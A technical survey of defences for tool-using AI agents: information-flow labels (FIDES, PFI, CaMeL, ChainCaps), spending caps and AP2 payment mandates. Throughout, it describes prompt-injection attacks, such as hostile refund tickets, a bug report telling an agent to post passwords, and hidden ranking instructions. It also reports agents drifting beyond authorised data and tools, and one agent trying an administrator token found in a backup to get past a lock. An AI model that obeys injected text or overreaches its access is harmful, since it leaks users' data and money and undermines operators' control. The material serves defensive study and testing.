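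3. It calls `send_message` with the recipient from the user's request and the second variable as the message.

No email could have influenced the choice of tool or recipient, so the call satisfies a rule that both must be trusted. The message may still be wrong, for example because the second model followed an instruction in one of the emails to write an empty summary.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the data. For example, it may have to create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer about the email to "yes" or "no". An attacker who wrote the email can make that answer wrong but can't use it to pass an instruction to the planning model. The policy can then permit the next call even though one bit of its input is untrusted.

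Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the checks reduced it to 0. These counts exclude blocked calls that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks, as well as some actions that their policy permits. They also marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

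The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in three environments. It did worse in travel, where the policy permitted many of the necessary calls even after the agent had read untrusted data, so hiding the data only made the work harder for GPT-4o. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Other failures follow from the rule itself, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the checks are meant to prevent.

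**PFI** gives its two agents different access rights. The trusted agent has the user's full permissions but sees untrusted data only as identifiers such as `#DATA0`. The untrusted agent reads the raw text but has a restricted access token, which gives it no tools by default. PFI asks for the user's approval before untrusted data enters a privileged call or the agent's final answer, and before the trusted agent follows instructions found in such data. Each request shows the data, its source and how the agent will use it.

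Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models on a version of AgentDojo to which they added attacks that use false information. Without PFI, at least one attack succeeded in 39 to 81 percent of tasks, depending on the model, while no attacks succeeded with it. The average share of tasks that the agent completed without any attack succeeding rose from 27.84 to 55.67 percent. But they counted an attack as defeated whenever PFI alerted the user, so the zero success rate depends on users refusing every harmful request. Asking about every call would have produced 4.11 alerts per task. PFI produced 1.49, which would be about 60 alerts a day for an employee with 40 tickets.

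**CaMeL**, whose fixed programs did badly on AgentDyn's changing tasks, has the planning model write each program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the interpreter checks individual tool calls against a policy based on the origins of their data.

| | FIDES | PFI | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
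| How the planning model handles untrusted data | Through variables, which it can open at the cost of a stricter label | Through identifiers, unless the user approves opening one | Through variables in a program written in advance |
| What the gate relies on | Labels and rules for each tool | Trust settings, two access tokens and the user's answers | The origin of each value and rules for each tool |
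| What the agent must be able to do | Work with variables and ask precise questions about them | Work with identifiers and delegate reading | Write the complete program before seeing any data |

In about three quarters of the tasks that an ordinary agent completed but PFI did not, the model had trouble with this indirect way of working, either using an identifier wrongly or asking the untrusted agent a poor question. Kim and colleagues used models from 2024, and current ones may do better. PFI also took 63 percent more time and 91 percent more tokens on AgentDojo.

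FIDES is now available to developers as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's software kit for building agents. Microsoft (2026) announced the feature in May 2026, and its documentation from June lists only a Python version, with one for .NET to follow. PFI's code is public. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes replacing CaMeL's Python-based interpreter with one for a simpler, security-oriented language, because Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove where data can flow.

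Microsoft's documentation describes using labels to block an attack much like call D. A public bug report contains instructions for an agent to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The gate lets the agent read the file but marks everything in the agent's context as private, then blocks the public comment.

In this version, the output of a tool with no label counts as untrusted by default, which is cautious, but it also counts as public. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads the password file, a check on confidentiality alone would let the agent post the passwords. Microsoft also offers a trial mode that applies labels without blocking anything, so a developer can see how many legitimate calls the gate would refuse before turning it on.

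### ChainCaps and permitted destinations

ChainCaps gives each value a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. A destination combines an operation with a scope, such as sending data to one web address or writing files in one folder. A budget can therefore specify that the shop may send an order to its courier but not to a supplier, which a label such as "private" can't. Reader lists in FIDES similarly limit which people a value may reach, but a budget can also cover folders and commands.

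When a tool t combines values x₁ to xₖ into a new value y, ChainCaps calculates the new budget as

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Here ∩ keeps only the destinations that all the sets share, and Pass(t) is the largest budget that the output of t may have. Suppose the shop sets these budgets:

- customer 318's order: staff screens, the courier, customer 318
- customer 402's order: staff screens, the courier, customer 402

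The agent may send a summary of both orders to staff screens and the courier, but not to either customer. So it can still ask the courier about two late parcels in one email, while ChainCaps blocks it from sending the summary to the attacker's address.

Because an intersection never adds a destination, no sequence of tools can restore one that an earlier step removed. ChainCaps therefore permits a call only if every source that contributed to it allowed that destination from the start. An authorised party can make an exception, but ChainCaps requires a signed token that works only once and only for that request. ChainCaps also keeps a budget for everything in the model's input, since the model may use any of it in a later call.

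ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither needs changing. Jiang and colleagues tested it with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. It cut the attack success rate from 25–68 percent, depending on the model, to 0–4.8 percent, and the agents completed 96–100 percent of the harmless tasks. But on a harder set of harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45 percent, or 20 percent if it reset the budget of the model's input between tasks.

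Most of the remaining attacks used a shell, for instance to write a script that sends the data when run later. The proxy can monitor the agent writing the file but not what the script does.

The paper also compares ChainCaps with FIDES and PFI on recorded attacks. ChainCaps blocked 59.5 percent of those from GPT-5.1, while FIDES blocked 16.1 percent and PFI 10.1 percent. The FIDES and PFI figures come from simplified models of one feature of each system, so they don't show how the complete systems would have performed.

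ChainCaps gets its budgets from manifests. A manifest is a declaration of what a tool reads, what it does and where its output may go. Jiang and colleagues varied the quality of the manifests and left everything else the same:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Written naively | 27.3% | 50% |

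A provider can falsify a manifest, like any other declaration, but honest mistakes can also do damage. In these results, the naive manifests permitted most of the attacks and blocked half of the legitimate work.

### One wrong manifest in a large catalogue

A defence that blocks 90.9 percent of attacks can still fail against an attacker who can choose his target, because he needs only one source whose data may leave. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) calculates the probability that a catalogue contains at least one such source.

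Suppose a catalogue has M confidential sources, and somebody writes a policy for each. Let p be the probability that a policy is wrong in a way that lets data out. Each policy is right with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all M policies are right with probability (1 − p)^M, so the chance of at least one open path is

1 − (1 − p)^M

The table gives the values for p = 0.08, in catalogues where 30 percent of the tools are confidential sources.

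| Tools | Confidential sources (M) | Share of attacks blocked | Chance of at least one open path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71% |
| 100 | 30 | 92% | 92% |
| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99.3% |

Adding sources does not change the share of attacks blocked, because that share is an average over the sources, but each added source raises the chance that at least one path is open. To keep that chance at 5 percent with 60 sources, the rate of wrong policies would have to be below 0.09 percent.

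Karunanithi checked the formula by generating 2,000 catalogues of each size and trying to send data from every confidential source through ChainCaps to an outside address. With 200 tools, 99.4 percent of the catalogues had an open path. Intersecting the budgets didn't help, because the false permission was in the source's own budget and the tools in between passed it on. A second system, OpenAPPA, made the same decision as ChainCaps on all 488,400 test paths. With correct manifests, neither system let any attack through.

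To steal anything through an open path, an attacker still has to find the path and get the agent to use it, and another control may stop him.

#### When errors are related

The same person or model often writes many manifests, so errors in them are unlikely to be independent. Karunanithi had 15 language models write manifests for 28 tools, 19 of them confidential sources. Some models made very few mistakes, and others made the same mistake repeatedly. With the company's policy in the prompt, the errors were so strongly correlated that a catalogue with 60 sources behaved as if it had about 5 independent decisions. At p = 0.08, the chance of an open path was therefore 35 percent, compared with 99 percent if the errors had been independent.

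Related errors leave fewer catalogues open, but the open ones have more faulty sources. Open catalogues with 200 tools had an average of 13.7, compared with 4.8 under independent errors. The estimate of 5 decisions is also quite uncertain because it depends on which models wrote the manifests, and 12 of the 15 were small models that run on a local machine.

#### Manifests for 114 real tools

The same models also wrote manifests for 114 tools from the public servers of GitHub, PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Sentry. Karunanithi compared these manifests with rules written by OpenAPPA's developers, which classify 93 of the tools as returning restricted data. Manifests written from the tools' descriptions alone blocked 89 percent of attacks on average, but 9 of the 15 catalogues had an open path. Adding the company's policy to the prompt reduced that number to 6 but hardly changed the share of attacks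 blocked.

With the policy, the three most capable models made one such error in 279 decisions. That error left one of their catalogues open, even though 92 of 93 attacks were blocked. These counts cover only permission to send data to any web address, so errors involving email or files would add to them. A test that tried only web addresses could miss most of the open catalogues in the simulation.

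The support agent has two confidential sources, `search_tickets` and `read_order`. Even at an error rate of 8 percent, the chance of an open path would be about 15 percent. An employee can reduce it by checking both policies carefully. A company with 60 confidential sources can't rely on an average score and has to test each source against every outward channel.

### Exceeding a task's limits without an attacker

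Combinations of calls can also go wrong without an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that go beyond what a task authorises because extra access seems useful. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email from a contact record. The record is sufficient, but the agent also searches private customer histories and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

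The researchers distinguish four kinds of drift:

- **Data:** the agent reads information that the task doesn't require.
- **Tools:** it uses a tool outside its permitted set.
- **Scope:** it takes on work that nobody requested.
- **Time:** it continues after it should have stopped.

Their benchmark has 648 tasks in seven fields, including finance, security and office work. Each task has a permitted route that takes some effort and an unauthorised shortcut. The tool results contain realistic details that make the shortcut seem natural, but no instructions to take it. A fixed rule detects drift by comparing the agent's calls with a list of forbidden ones, and a language model judges whether the agent completed the task.

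Across 13 models and 25,207 recorded runs, the models that completed more tasks also tended to drift more often. Four of the results show the range:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

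Llama-4-Maverick rarely drifted, but it also rarely finished a task, so its low drift rate isn't evidence of restraint. The capable models usually didn't need the shortcut, since at least one recorded run completed the task without drift for 86.18 percent of the tasks analysed. Making the agent write a plan first reduced drift in three of the four models tested, but mostly because those models got less done. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, drift fell from 61 to 8 percent of runs, while the success rate among runs without drift fell from 94 to 23 percent.

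These percentages don't measure how often agents drift in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues normally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the two models in those trials, which may partly explain why it has the highest rate. A person who reviewed 20 of the finished tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70 percent of them, so some of the drift may have been hard to avoid.

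Reading too much data was the most common kind of drift for nearly every model, and it usually happened early in a run. If an agent's gate uses labels, the extra reading can block legitimate replies even when no data leaks. Suppose the support agent is writing an apology to customer 318 and looks up customer 402's similar complaint for ideas. The combined label then permits only staff to read what the agent writes, so the gate blocks the apology. Limiting `read_order` to customer 318's orders prevents the lookup, so the agent can send its reply.

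## Limiting amounts, rates and total spending

Reader labels can stop call D but not call C, the undeserved refund of 90 dollars. The shop's refund rule sends that call to an employee for review. Judging every complaint about a broken cup takes time, so the shop may decide to pay claims under 100 dollars without a review. Call C then passes every check, but the shop can still limit how many such refunds it pays and how fast.

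### Kinds of cap

A cap on money can apply to one call, one customer, one period or everything the agent pays out. The support agent could have all four:

| Cap | Example | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Per call | 200 dollars per refund | One large mistake |
| Per customer | 150 dollars in 30 days | Repeated claims from one account |
| Per period | 2,000 dollars in 24 hours | Many small refunds in a short time |
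| In total | 20,000 dollars until an employee renews the budget | A theft that continues for weeks |

Other kinds of damage need their own units. For email, the gate should count recipients, because a single call may list a thousand. Limiting how many orders the agent may read for each ticket protects against data theft better than capping emails, since one message can carry hundreds of customer records. For deletions, the size of what a call deletes matters more than the number of calls. PocketOS lost its database and backups through one deletion. Computing cost needs a separate cap, because an agent can run up a large bill with its model provider without paying out any refunds.

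A budget only limits actions that something else has authorised. In Agent libOS, for example, an unspent budget can't make up for a missing capability. Likewise, an employee who sees that 600 dollars remain for the day still doesn't know whether the next customer is owed a refund, and a cap of 200 dollars per refund doesn't make 200 dollars a reasonable amount for a 90-dollar order. The gate should therefore check the budget only after every other check has passed.

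### What a daily total saves

Suppose somebody posts the text of the hostile ticket on a forum, and 500 customers send it in, each about a real order of 90 dollars. Without a limit on total spending, the agent pays out 500 × 90 = 45,000 dollars. The cap per call doesn't help because every refund is below 200 dollars, and the cap per customer doesn't help because each customer asks only once.

With a daily limit of 2,000 dollars, the agent pays 22 refunds of 90 dollars each, for a total of 1,980 dollars. The gate refuses the next refund because it would bring the total to 2,070 dollars. The shop has still lost 1,980 dollars, and the gate hasn't identified any of the tickets as fraudulent.

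### Two refunds at the same moment

This calculation assumes that the refund service handles calls one after another. After 21 refunds it has paid 1,890 dollars, which leaves 110. Suppose two sub-agents, working on different tickets, then request 90 dollars each at the same moment. The service reads the total for the first call, and the remaining 110 dollars is enough. Before recording that payment, it reads the same total for the second call, so it pays both and the total reaches 2,070 dollars. The lock in the shop's refund rule doesn't prevent this, because it covers a single order and these refunds are for two different orders.

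The overrun grows with the number of simultaneous calls. If all 500 arrived before the service recorded any payment, it would pay the full 45,000 dollars.

In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) measured how often a similar error let two requests spend the same payment token. It never happened with one worker process, because nothing else could run between checking the token and recording its use. With two processes, it happened in 30 percent of trials when that gap was 0.1 milliseconds, in 57 percent when it was 2 milliseconds, and in every trial when the requests were synchronised. A shop that tests its budget on one process could therefore miss the error until it adds a second.

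### Reserving before the call and settling after it

The remedy is to set the money aside before paying. Let L be the limit, S the amount already spent, R the amount reserved for payments in progress, and x the new refund. The service does the following:

1. In one indivisible database operation, it checks that S + R + x ≤ L and, if so, adds x to R.
2. If the refund doesn't fit, the service refuses the call or sends it to an employee.
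3. Otherwise it sends the refund to the payment company with an idempotency key.
4. It settles the reservation according to the result.

In the example, L is 2,000 and S is 1,890. The first call brings the sum to 1,980 and passes. For the second, the sum is 1,890 + 90 + 90 = 2,070, so the service refuses it, even though the first payment is still pending.

The first step has to happen in a place that all copies of the service share, because a lock inside one process doesn't stop a second process from reading the old total. Louck used a database update that takes effect only if the token is still unused. When four copies of the gate shared one database and used this update, they accepted no token twice in 200 trials.

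How the service settles a reservation depends on what it learns from the payment company:

| Result | What the service does |
|---|---|
| The refund went through | Moves the amount from "reserved" to "spent" |
| The refund definitely failed | Releases the amount |
| No answer, or an unclear one | Keeps the amount reserved and asks again with the same key |

The last case needs the most care, because if the service released the money after a minute without an answer, a slow connection would reopen the budget while the payments were still going through. An attacker who could slow the connection might do so deliberately. The service can safely repeat the request as long as it uses the same idempotency key. If the result is still unclear at the end of the day, an employee can look it up in the payment company's statement. Meanwhile, the budget is up to 90 dollars too small, which is a minor inconvenience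 compared with an unlimited overrun.

### Costs that become known only afterwards

The amount of a refund is set before the service pays it. The cost of a call to a language model is less certain in advance, because the provider charges for the text the model produces as well as the text it reads. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, present a framework that gives agents budgets, deadlines and stopping conditions. They point out that software gets the count of tokens (the units of text providers charge for) only when a call ends. It can then refuse the next call, but one expensive call may already have exceeded the budget.

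In one of Ye and Tan's own tests, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) worked on 50 topics. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule that the agents' budgets together stay within the total, but that rule only limits the budgets the software hands out. A developer can reduce such overruns by limiting the length of the model's answer, which most providers allow, and by refusing any call whose longest possible answer wouldn't fit the budget.

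A late check is still much better than none. Ye and Tan cite a case from late 2025 in which two of a team's four research agents kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days, and the team learned of it from a bill for 47,000 dollars. The team had set no budget or stopping condition, and nobody was monitoring the cost. The agents held no funds and paid nobody, but they still spent their owner's money just by running. A cap of 500 dollars a day would have kept the bill near 5,500 dollars, even with some overrun on each day's last call.

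In another experiment, Ye and Tan had one agent write code and a second review it, on 70 programming problems. The pair used 3,461 tokens on average with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and 34,606 with no budget and up to six rounds. They solved 52.9 percent of the problems with the limits and 60.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents with a budget also received reminders of how much they had left, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction in tokens came from the cap itself.

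### A catalogue of 63 budget overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of agents that spent more on computing than their operators intended. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents. Most of the others are gaps that maintainers acknowledged or requests for a missing budget feature.

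Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failing step, were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 entries involved costs that the operator couldn't see properly, 13 involved input that kept growing, and 12 involved the lack of any budget feature. In 11 entries, an agent had handed work to several others that spent at the same time. A second person independently classified the entries and agreed well with Khan on which were confirmed incidents but only moderately on the causes, so these counts are approximate.

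One user reported the largest loss, about 2,150 dollars. Another lost 235 dollars in four days because of a fault in Claude Code. Developers often fixed such faults within days, but Khan found no case where they did so before somebody had lost money. The catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are, because Khan chose the projects partly for having such reports. It also leaves out commercial products whose makers keep their records private.

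Khan's remedy is a small library that reserves part of a budget before each model call. It estimates the highest likely cost, refuses the call if that amount doesn't fit the budget, and returns any unused amount to the budget when the provider reports the actual cost. If the call fails, the library counts the whole reservation as spent, since the provider may still charge for it.

To test this, Khan gave three agents a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent made one call that cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three found enough money in the budget and together spent 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, the total never exceeded 60. The trials were almost identical, so repeating them adds little evidence, but they reproduce the error in the refund example with real model calls.

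However, reserving money before each call can block calls that would have fit within the limit. In the same test, only one of the three agents could make its call because two reservations would have totaled 62 units, although two actual calls would have cost only 46. Khan's standard estimate was typically four to six times the real cost. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of five cents, the library refused 18 tasks and left about a fifth of the money unspent. The estimate can also be too low for models that reason at length before they answer, because providers may bill for hidden text that the usual length limit doesn't cover.

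The library is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or uses it again after dividing it. A four-line Python counter enforced the cap equally well for a single agent, so the compiler's check is mainly useful when several agents share a budget and a programmer forgets to lock it.

### Dividing a budget between agents

Agents can each receive part of a budget instead of sharing all of it. Whoever hands out a part must subtract it from what remains, so that the parts never add up to more than the whole. Ye and Tan suggest keeping back 10 to 15 percent for unexpected costs and returning whatever an agent doesn't use to a common pool.

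*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that divides budgets in this way when one agent hands work to another. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. If an agent with 1,000 tokens gave another agent −500, the library subtracted −500 from the first agent's budget, leaving it with 1,500. An agent that could choose the amount could have increased its own budget any number of times. The same version also let agents continue after they had used up a dollar budget.

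Version 0.0.4 fixed both errors. It accepts only finite amounts of zero or more, much as Mellafe Zuvic's corrected gate does for payments. Concordat also refuses to give an agent an unlimited budget if the agent delegating to it has a limited one. Otherwise an agent could escape its limit by delegating.

Dividing the shop's daily refund total in advance would work badly. With 40 tickets a day and one sub-agent for each, an equal share of 2,000 dollars is 50 dollars, so the gate would refuse a proper refund of 90 dollars while other sub-agents had money they didn't need. A single total with reservations is better, since all refunds already pass through the same service. Computing costs are easier to divide, because most tickets need about the same amount of computing. A separate computing budget for each ticket also limits a hostile ticket that sends the model into a loop to its own share.

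### Payment limits that a user signs

The shop can enforce its refund limits because it runs the service that pays refunds. An agent that buys things for a user deals with many merchants, and none of them knows what the user agreed to. The user's limits therefore have to be sent with the payment in a form that other companies can check.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, uses signed records called mandates to limit what an agent can buy. If the user is present, they approve the exact order and the payment. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made in the user's absence. For these, the user approves a set of limits in advance in an open mandate. The agent later assembles an order within those limits and signs a closed mandate for it with its own key.

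According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the signed limits can include these:

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of the payment |
| Budget | The total over several payments |
| Recurrence | How the agent may reuse the mandate |
| Allowed payee | Which merchants may receive money |
| Allowed payment instrument | Which card or account the agent may use |

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes who has to check signed limits. The credential provider, which supplies the user's payment details, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If the closed mandate fits the open one, the credential provider issues a payment token limited to that purchase. The merchant checks the mandate for the order, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to it. Each has to do its own checks rather than rely on another's,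 because a signed limit has no effect if nobody compares the payment with it.

The credential provider can check the size of a single payment using only the two mandates, but to check a budget it must also keep a record of all earlier payments under the same mandate. That record needs the same protection against simultaneous calls as the shop's daily total. According to the documentation of Farigate, which sells a gate for agents, the gate records a mandate's budget and recurrence limits but doesn't enforce them yet.

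Louck examined the sample code for version 0.2 and reports 14 flaws. One is an underflow in the budget calculation, where subtracting too much can produce a huge balance instead of a negative one. Others let two requests use the same payment token, or leave the limit on payees unenforced, which Louck attributes to the specification. Louck found nearly all of the flaws by reading the code, without moving any money, and Google's reward programme for open-source flaws declined the reports. A payment company's own system may be safer than the samples, but developers often start from sample code.

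Mandates are also optional in UCP, a protocol for online shopping. *AP2 Mandates*, part of UCP's August 2026 version, makes them an extension that applies only if both the merchant and the agent's platform support it.

### Prompt injection before the signature

A signature shows that nobody has changed a limit since the user approved it. It doesn't show that the limit was what the user wanted. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a test system they built themselves, since they found no complete public one. A user asks an agent to buy one camera for at most 50 dollars, in the user's absence. The attack works as follows:

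1. An update has changed the instructions of the sub-agent that compares mandates with the user's request. It now accepts deviations that seem justified by the context.
2. A dishonest merchant's catalogue claims that a 50-dollar purchase may need up to 80 dollars of headroom.
3. The merchant's price tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and no payee. The agent copies the range into the mandate and leaves out any limit on payees.
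4. The approval screen presents the 80 dollars as headroom, and the user approves.
5. The merchant charges 80 dollars for the camera.

Every signature is valid, and the payment is within the signed limit. The user saw the higher figure, so this is persuasion rather than forgery. The merchant also treats the maximum as permission to charge that much. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code compare the maximum with the user's own limit before anyone signs, and that the approval screen show the exact maximum and flag an unrestricted payee.

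A price limit doesn't help if the attack changes which product the agent recommends. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2's first version, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in 10 of 10 trials, and in none of 10 without it. In a separate attack, a user's own prompts got the agent to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. The mandates remained valid throughout. The experiment was small and used an older model. The user still had to approve each purchase, but a user who sees a reasonable price has little reason to suspect that a merchant manipulated the ranking.

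### How attackers get around a cap

An attacker who knows the shop's daily limit can stay just below it. At 22 refunds a day, the 500 hostile tickets take 23 days and still cost 45,000 dollars. The daily limit saves money only if somebody notices the refunds during that time. The overall limit of 20,000 dollars helps because an employee has to renew it. If the employee looks at what the agent paid before renewing it, the refunds would stop after 222 at the latest.

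Random checks make slow theft riskier. Suppose ordinary code randomly picks one refund in twenty for an employee to examine. The chance that 22 fraudulent refunds all escape examination is 0.95^22, or about 32 percent. After three days, with 66 such refunds, the chance falls to about 3 percent. The employee must also recognise the fraud, which is easier when a dozen similar tickets contain the same lines of text.

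An attacker can get around the cap per customer by spreading the attack over many accounts. The shop can also add up refunds by payment card or delivery address, but an attacker can vary these too, and members of one household may share them. The cap works best if accounts are expensive to create, which is true to some extent for refunds because each account needs a real order.

The cap itself can also become the target. An attacker who wants to harm the shop, or a crowd that has read the forum post, can use up the 2,000 dollars by nine in the morning. Customers with genuine claims then get nothing until the next day. Several measures reduce this damage:

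- When the total runs out, the gate sends further refunds to an employee instead of refusing them.
- The shop sets aside part of the total for refunds with a recorded return or loss, which a false claim alone can't use.
- An hourly cap of 300 dollars, for instance, limits the agent to three 90-dollar refunds an hour, so an attack in the morning can't consume the whole day's money.
- The software alerts an employee when spending reaches half the total unusually early.

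The first measure passes the flood of tickets on to the employees, so the number of approval requests needs a cap too.

### Choosing the numbers

A cap has to be high enough to allow normal use. Suppose the shop's 40 refund tickets a day come to about 1,400 dollars, and the busiest day of the past three months reached 1,850 dollars. A daily cap below 1,850 dollars would have blocked genuine refunds on that day.

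The highest daily cap the shop can set depends on the loss it can tolerate. In the worst case, an attacker takes the whole cap every day until somebody stops the agent, so the loss is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before that happens. If nobody checks the refunds over a two-day weekend and the owner can bear a loss of 5,000 dollars, the cap can be at most 2,500 dollars. The shop's cap of 2,000 dollars is between the lowest and highest suitable caps.

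If the busiest day had reached 3,000 dollars, no cap would have satisfied both conditions. The shop could then have someone check the refunds on Saturday too, which would shorten the delay to one day and raise the highest acceptable cap to 5,000 dollars. It could also send more refunds to employees, so that fewer count towards the agent's total.

If the shop's daily total resets at midnight, an attacker can take 1,980 dollars just before midnight and another 1,980 just after. Limiting the total over the past 24 hours prevents this.

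Customers return more goods during a sale, so an employee can raise the cap beforehand for a fixed number of days. The agent shouldn't be able to raise it, and neither should a program that recalculates the cap from recent spending. If an attacker stole a little every day, that program would treat the thefts as normal spending and raise the cap.

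## Testing the controls and reading the results

A spending limit that works with one worker process can fail when the shop adds a second, and a check that rejects 9,000 dollars may accept NaN. Ordinary use rarely exposes these faults, so the shop has to make the calls that expose them before an attacker does.

### A script in place of the model

The most direct test replaces the model with a script that emits whatever calls the tester chooses. *Agenra* (a language for writing agent permissions) sets the standard that a gate should meet here: *Agenra* (2026) requires it to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The shop can run the test as follows:

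1. Set up a copy of the agent's software with a mock payment company and a mock mail server, each of which keeps its own log.
2. List every tool on the allowlist, and add a few that are not on it.
3. Write hostile calls for each tool. For `issue_refund`, these include another customer's order, 9,000 dollars on a 90-dollar order, a second refund of the same order, NaN as the amount, a missing argument, and two refunds at the same moment.
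4. Send each call with the gate switched off, and drop any that does no damage even then.
5. Send the remaining calls through the gate, by the same route as the live agent's calls.
6. Have a separate checker compare the mock services' records with what the shop meant to allow.
7. Run ordinary tasks with the real model and the gate on, and count refused calls and unfinished tasks.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 hostile calls, which included invisible characters, look-alike letters, values of the wrong type, altered tool names and missing idempotency keys. The current version refused all of them. The same tests had exposed the NaN error in an earlier version. In a further test, a language model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the gate's reason for every refusal. The gate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. The other rounds produced nine malformed replies and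 two harmless calls. An attacking model can find tricks that the tester overlooked, but it may also keep trying poor ones, so testers should use one in addition to scripted tests.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes its tests of fixed checks as tests of functional correctness, not statistical tests of security. A gate that follows fixed rules gives the same answer to the same call, so repeating one hostile refund call a hundred times reveals almost nothing new. Varying the call may expose a gap in the rules. Repetition is useful when testing simultaneous calls, because their result depends on timing.

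### Judging real effects

The checker must not share code with the gate. If both use a parser that misreads an amount, both will approve the wrong refund. Aljumaily and colleagues' checker converts arguments to a standard form itself and never consults the defence under test. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, a benchmark for the security settings of coding agents, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) inspect files, databases and the logs of the server that would receive stolen data. They point out that an agent can refuse in words and still make the forbidden call, so its final answer is unreliable.

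Two separate logs can also show which component prevented the damage. In a test of coding agents for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), one agent tried to clear a lock through a forbidden address, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate's log contains seven refusals, and the mock service's log contains none of the refused requests. If even one had appeared there, the gate's log would not have been reliable evidence that the gate blocked them.

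Attack success should be reported with three other measures:

- **Severity.** Two gates may each let through three attacks out of a hundred, but three misleading notes cost the shop less than three refunds of 9,000 dollars.
- **Wrongly refused calls.** A gate that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In one of the tests for *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, full enforcement also blocked every harmless privileged request that came from a user or a tool.
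- **Unfinished work.** An agent may find another way after a wrong refusal, or it may give up, so the number of refusals alone doesn't show how much work the gate prevents.

Before turning on a new rule, the shop can replay old sessions to look for calls the rule would wrongly refuse. Yu and colleagues did this with their compiled rules and flagged any rule that would have refused at least 90 percent of a tool's calls in successful sessions. One of their rules never came up in those sessions, so the replay provided no evidence about it.

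### When the model declines to attack

If the model ignores the hostile text, it never requests the harmful call, and the gate has nothing to refuse. A low attack success rate then reflects the model's resistance to the attack, not the gate's effectiveness. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the gate refused requests in only 5 of 90 steps, and agents without a gate committed violations in 4 of 60 runs. Reporting "no violations in 90 steps" would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the gate had prevented.

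Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, had this problem when they tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo's office environment, attack success was 0 percent both with and without Progent. In one session they checked, a calendar entry contained an instruction to email a security code to the attacker, but the model read the entry and only answered the user's question about appointments. The office tasks therefore couldn't show whether Progent works. Including them, Progent's average attack success is 4.2 percent. Excluding them, it is about 6.4 percent, down from 38.7 percent with no defence.

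Narisetty and colleagues' test of a cleverer attack has a similar weakness. They disguised the harmful action as an authorised step, hoping that the model that writes Progent's policies would permit it. Attack success fell to 2.6 percent, but they suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The low rate may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

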